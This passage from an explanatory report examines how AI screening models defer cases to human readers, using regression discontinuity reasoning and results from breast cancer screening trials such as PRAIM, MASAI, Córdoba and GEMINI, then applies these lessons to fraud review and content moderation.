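Each case goes either to a person or to the model, so only one of the two outcomes happens. For deferred cases, a developer can often run the model anyway and check its unused answer. The average difference between the person's results and the model's shows how much deferral helped on those cases. This doesn't work if nobody stored the model's answers, and it doesn't show how people would have done on the cases the model kept.

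If the system defers every case whose score $s$ exceeds a cut-off $\kappa$, the developer can compare cases on either side of it. A case just above the cut-off is almost the same as one just below, except that a person answers the first and the model the second. The effect of deferral at the cut-off is therefore the jump in average outcome there:

$$\tau(\kappa)=\lim_{s\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[O\mid s]-\lim_{s\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[O\mid s].$$

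Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. It assumes that the average outcome under each option changes smoothly with the score near the cut-off, so that any sudden jump comes from the deferral. The assumption would fail if, say, staff also ordered an extra test for every case above the same cut-off.

Suppose the model is right on 78% of cases just below the cut-off and people are right on 84% of those just above it. Deferral then raises accuracy by 6 percentage points at the cut-off. If a review costs less than that gain is worth and people have time to spare, the service should lower the cut-off to defer more cases. If deferral lowers accuracy there, the service should defer fewer. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, and getting its standard error down to 2 points would take about 770 cases on each side.

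The framework also assumes that the outcome of one case does not depend on whether the system defers others. This assumption fails if people tire as deferrals accumulate, or if they lose accuracy when they see too many cases of one kind, as participants did in Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment. The jump then measures only the effect of deferring one more case at the current workload, not how accurate people would be if the service moved the cut-off and sent them twice as many cases. To measure that, the service would have to vary the workload, for example by using different cut-offs in randomly chosen weeks.

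## Results in breast cancer screening and other services

Researchers have tested routing during routine breast cancer screening. Many European programmes, including the British ones, use double reading, in which two readers examine each mammogram. In Germany, if either radiologist is suspicious, both discuss the case with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The programme in Córdoba, Spain, has no such conference and recalls a woman if either reader wants to, according to *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*.

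Screening suits routing because nearly all scans are normal. In a large German study, radiologists recalled 42 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in 6. A model could therefore take over much of the reading even if it were reliable only on plainly normal scans. Screening also produces the records that a deferral rule needs: two human opinions on each scan, a biopsy result for suspected cancers, and another scan two or three years later for most women who were cleared.

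### Decision referral

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed *decision referral* in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*. A model gives each scan a score between 0 and 1. It classifies scans below a lower threshold as normal and scans above an upper threshold as suspicious, and refers the rest to a radiologist. In their main version, 97% of the cancers in a validation set scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the normal scans scored below the upper one.

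They tested this on stored scans from two German sites that had supplied no training data, with 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal scans. The last two rows of the table use other pairs of thresholds.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly cleared by the model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral, main version | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
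| Fewer referrals, fewer false alarms | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| More cancers found, more false alarms | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The model was worse than the radiologist on both measures, but the main version of the combination was better than either, so it achieved complementarity. The lower threshold dismissed about 3% of cancers, but the upper threshold more than made up for this by catching cancers that a single reader had missed.

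The comparison is with a single reader, but German screening uses two. The data included only cancers that double reading had found, so double reading has a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the study could not count any cancers that the model detected but both readers missed. Leibig and colleagues also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident prediction. Vara, which makes the system, funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

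When the model settles cases at both ends of the scale, the share of cancers among the scans referred to radiologists stays close to that in the whole population. The radiologists would therefore not face the kind of lopsided mix that made people less accurate in Pesenti and colleagues' galaxy experiment.

### PRAIM: the same idea with radiologists in charge

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of Vara's system in the German programme that covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software no longer decided any case on its own. It tagged 56.7% of scans as "normal" in the radiologist's list, but a radiologist still read them. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed a warning only if the radiologist had already judged the scan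 normal. The radiologist could then accept or reject the warning.

When at least one of the two radiologists used the software, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. The increase was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same, at 37.4 per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it.

Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the software, so women were not assigned to the two groups at random. The radiologists could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged scans with the software and then switched to their older program for the rest, partly because it had better tools for suspicious cases. The control group therefore got more than its share of cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan and weight the cases so that the two groups had a similar mix of tags and readers.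 Without the weights, the software group had 6.4 cancers and 44.5 recalls per 1,000, and the control group had 6.0 and 38.4. The finding that recalls did not rise therefore depends on the adjustment, although it held up with other methods of adjustment.

The warnings probably account for most of the extra cancers. Radiologists saw 2,233 warnings and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group. The second reader might have caught some of these anyway. A warning is advice to a radiologist who has already given an opinion, so PRAIM's gain in detection provides little evidence about routing.

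Some of the extra cancers may also have been harmless. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early growth that may never spread, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance.

#### If nobody had read the normal scans

Eisemann and colleagues modelled full automation by treating every normal-tagged scan in the AI group as cleared. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower. Automation would have reduced detection only slightly because radiologists found cancer in just 20 of the 1,905 women they recalled with normal-tagged scans in the AI group. It would have missed those 20 cancers and spared the other 1,885 women an unnecessary recall.

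Across both groups, radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 scans tagged as normal, about one in 5,800. They may have missed others, which would be detected only in later years.

Automation would remove 56.7% of the reads but a smaller share of the reading time. Radiologists in the AI group spent an average of 39 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 67 seconds on any other, so at those speeds automation would save about 43% of their reading time. In the model, radiologists read the remaining scans as they do now, although cancer would be more than twice as common among them. Only scans tagged as normal skip the radiologist in this scenario, whereas Leibig and colleagues' version also removes the most suspicious scans.

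### Córdoba: a strategy that leaves scans unread

Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis*, tested a strategy that clears some scans without a human reader. Their trial included 31,301 women in Córdoba between 2022 and 2024. A commercial model, Transpara, scored each scan from 1 to 10. Under the AI strategy, scans scoring 7 or less counted as normal and went unread, and two radiologists read the others with the model's help.

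The trial was paired, so no woman depended on the model alone. Each scan also went through standard double reading without AI, according to the trial's registration, as copied by Syfrah (2021). If the model wrongly cleared a scan, the standard readers could still find the cancer. Either strategy could apparently lead to a recall, since the published results include cancers that only one of the two had found. The design also compares the strategies on the same women, which removes the kind of selection that complicated PRAIM.

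| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human reads | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |

The number of reads fell by 63.6%, and detection rose by 15.2%. Recalls rose by 14.8%, or about 220 women for 30 more cancers.

The trial was designed to show that recalls would be *noninferior*, meaning that they would not exceed recalls under standard reading by more than a preset margin of 5%. The increase exceeded that margin, with a confidence interval of 9.0% to 20.6%. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, a trade report by Allegretto, nevertheless describes the recall rate as noninferior.

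The additional recalls and detected cancers must come from the scans that radiologists read with the model's help, because an unread scan cannot lead to a recall or a detection. The radiologists saw the model's marks and may have known that these were the riskier scans. In Córdoba, one reader's suspicion is also enough for a recall. A consensus conference, as used in Germany, might have filtered out some of the false alarms.

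*AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, OncoDaily's summary of the trial, reports that standard reading found 24 cancers that the AI strategy missed. Of those, 11 were in scans that the model had cleared, which radiologists do not read under the AI strategy. The AI strategy found 54 cancers that standard reading missed. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), from Transpara's maker ScreenPoint Medical, compares the 11 missed cancers with the 54. The fair comparison is 24 with 54, because cancers that radiologists missed under the AI strategy also count.

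Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, which build up a three-dimensional picture of the breast. Going by the published totals, the model cleared roughly 9,100 of these scans and 10,800 ordinary digital mammograms. Standard readers therefore found one cancer in about every 1,000 cleared tomosynthesis scans and one in about every 5,400 cleared mammograms, the latter close to PRAIM's figure. The same cut-off may therefore carry a different risk on a different type of machine, though the numbers are small. Tomosynthesis did better on recalls, which changed little with it but rose with digital mammography. Detection followed the same pattern.

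The paired trial cannot show what happens to women when their scans go unread, because every woman's scans were read. It also cannot compare the two strategies on *interval cancers*, those that appear between one screening and the next, because every woman received both. ScreenPoint Medical states that the US regulator has not cleared autonomous use of this kind and that the company's European certificate does not cover it. Without a reader, nobody would notice a badly taken image. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, want automatic checks of image quality and continuous monitoring of the model before any programme adopts it.

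### MASAI: one reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial assigned women at random and used the model to decide how many radiologists would read each scan. According to *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026), scans with a Transpara score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those with a score of 10 went to two. Radiologists could see the model's marks on scans that scored 8 or higher. The control group had ordinary double reading.

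Every woman's scan had at least one human reader, so AI could cut the number of reads by at most half. If a tenth of scans need two readers and the rest need one, the programme uses 1.1 reads per woman instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a measured reduction of 44.2%, with detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without.

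Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the 105,915 women for two years in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). Interval cancers include those that screening missed and fast-growing tumours that were not yet visible. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's target of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026). However, the confidence interval is wide enough that there may have been no reduction.

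Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and sensitivity was 73.8% without AI and 80.5% with it. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers, screen-detected or interval, that screening found, so it rises with every additional cancer detected, including any that would never have caused harm. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the difference may be cancers that the next round of screening would have caught, and some may be overdiagnosis, but a two-year follow-up cannot separate the two.

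MASAI is still the best evidence that a programme can reduce human reading without missing many more cancers, because it is the only one of these studies that both assigned participants at random and reported interval cancers. Miranda Gómez points out that the trial tested one model and one type of mammography machine in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists.

Some services already use AI routinely. In Denmark, reading workload fell by 33.5% and recalls fell by about 20.5% with AI-assisted reading, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. In November 2026, England launched a trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

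### Thresholds that no longer fit

A threshold chosen on old scans can be badly wrong on new ones. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) studied a Google model that could replace the second reader in England's National Health Service (NHS). On 115,973 past screenings, the model detected 54.1% of the cancers that emerged within 39 months, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% vs. 95.2%).

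In late 2023 and early 2024, researchers ran the model at 12 London sites of two screening services. It scored 9,266 new cases, but its results had no effect on anyone's care. The researchers aimed to keep the model's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. After about two weeks, the rate was far above that range, so they raised the threshold. The table shows the share of women that the model and the first reader would each have recalled.

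| | Model, first threshold | Reader, same weeks | Model, new threshold | Reader, same weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The model could still tell cancers from normal scans, with a per-breast AUROC of 0.98 on both the old and the new scans. But the scores had shifted, and the cut-off was still based on scans from around 2016. Newer equipment was one likely cause of the shift. In the past screenings, the model recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older machine from the same manufacturer. The mix of cases had also changed, and the human readers had become more specific.

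A service can compare recall rates within weeks because it doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. But a recall rate that looks right doesn't show that the model is recalling the right women, and recalls varied so much from week to week that a small drift would be hard to detect. Even after the correction, the recall rate at Service 2 was 5 points above its readers' rate, well outside the target.

A silent run would be a sensible precaution for any purchased model. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) used another commercial model, Mia, at NHS Grampian in Scotland. Its maker had recommended recalibrating it first, but the researchers had neither the time nor the permissions to do so. At the setting used in live screening, Mia flagged 14.6% of women, compared with 13.0% in an earlier study at the same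 site, possibly because the mammography machines had received new software.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of one commercial system. The older version gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer version gave it to 93.5%. A rule that sends every exam scored 10 to two readers would therefore treat some cancers differently after an update.

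#### Trying many rules on the same women

The GEMINI study in Grampian shows how a service can compare rules before it adopts one. All 10,889 women had ordinary double reading while the model read the same scans in the background. De Vries and colleagues then worked out what would have happened under 17 arrangements. In one, the model replaces the second reader only when both the first reader and the model classify the scan as normal. This would have cut the reading workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any cancer that double reading had found.

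In the live part of the study, radiologists looked again at scans that the two readers had cleared but the model had flagged. They did this for 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 more cancers. Adding this extra review to a version of the arrangement above would have raised detection by 10.4% with almost no change in recalls. It would have cut workload by 31% if one person reviewed each flagged scan, but by only 19% if three did.

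The practical failures were larger than some of these gains. A software fault kept the scans of 4,992 women from reaching the model, and the model could not read the scans of another 1,260 women because they fell outside its intended use. A programme that replaces readers with a model still needs enough staff to read such scans.

### What the rules know about radiologists

None of these systems learned its rule from estimates of how accurate radiologists are on different kinds of scan. All of them compare the model's score with one or more cut-offs:

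| Study | What the score decides | How the cut-offs were chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leibig and colleagues | Model or radiologist | By the combined accuracy of different pairs on past scans |
| PRAIM | Normal tag or warning | To tag about 60% of past scans and warn on 1.5% |
| Córdoba | No reader or two | Fixed in the trial's registration |
| MASAI | One reader or two | The maker's default |
| Google's model in the NHS | Whether the model would recall | On past local scans, then by recall rates |
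| GEMINI | Extra review, or no second reader | The maker's settings, based on the site's earlier scans |

Leibig and colleagues come closest to learning to defer, because radiologists' past decisions influenced which pair of thresholds they chose. Sossavi and colleagues list the thresholds used in 13 studies, including MASAI and the study by Leibig and colleagues. Most were the manufacturer's default or came from other data. One study used radiologists' past answers directly, setting its threshold at the lowest score of any cancer they had found in a validation set. CoDoC fits its score ranges to clinicians' opinions, but Dvijotham and colleagues tested it only on stored records.

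The field results are therefore evidence about selective prediction. For plainly normal scans, a better estimate of the radiologists' accuracy would probably add little, since only 20 of PRAIM's 1,905 recalls from such scans found cancer. It might help more on other scans, because radiologists and models have different strengths that a rule could detect in advance.

One such difference depends on whether a woman has been screened before. On first screenings, Google's model would have recalled 7.1% of women, compared with 11.8% for the first reader, and it found at least as many cancers. On later screenings, it recalled more women than the readers did, probably because readers can compare a new scan with the previous one, whereas the model uses only the current images. In GEMINI, the most common reason radiologists gave for dismissing a flag from the model was that earlier scans showed no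 notable change (53.6% of cases).

A learned rule could use whether a patient has earlier scans as an input and rely on the model more at first screenings, which a single threshold on the score cannot do.

### Testing a router in other services

The fraud studies described earlier, including FiFAR, used simulated analysts, and Lykouris and Weng's content moderation work assumes moderators are always right. Neither can show how real analysts or moderators would respond to a router, but a bank or platform could test this with the methods used in breast cancer screening.

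A paired trial would suit fraud review. Analysts would decide every alert as usual, while the bank recorded which alerts the model would have handled and what it would have decided. The trial would not reduce the analysts' work, but it would keep an untested rule from affecting customers. The bank would also learn within days whether the model was deferring far more cases than the staff could review.

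The true outcome is harder to obtain in fraud detection and content moderation than in breast cancer screening. A woman whom the readers clear usually comes back for another scan, and a missed cancer eventually produces symptoms. If a bank rejects an honest applicant, no later event reveals the mistake. To measure how often this happens, the bank would have to approve a small random sample of the applications it would otherwise reject and accept the losses from any fraud among them. In content moderation, the true label is often the opinion of other moderators.
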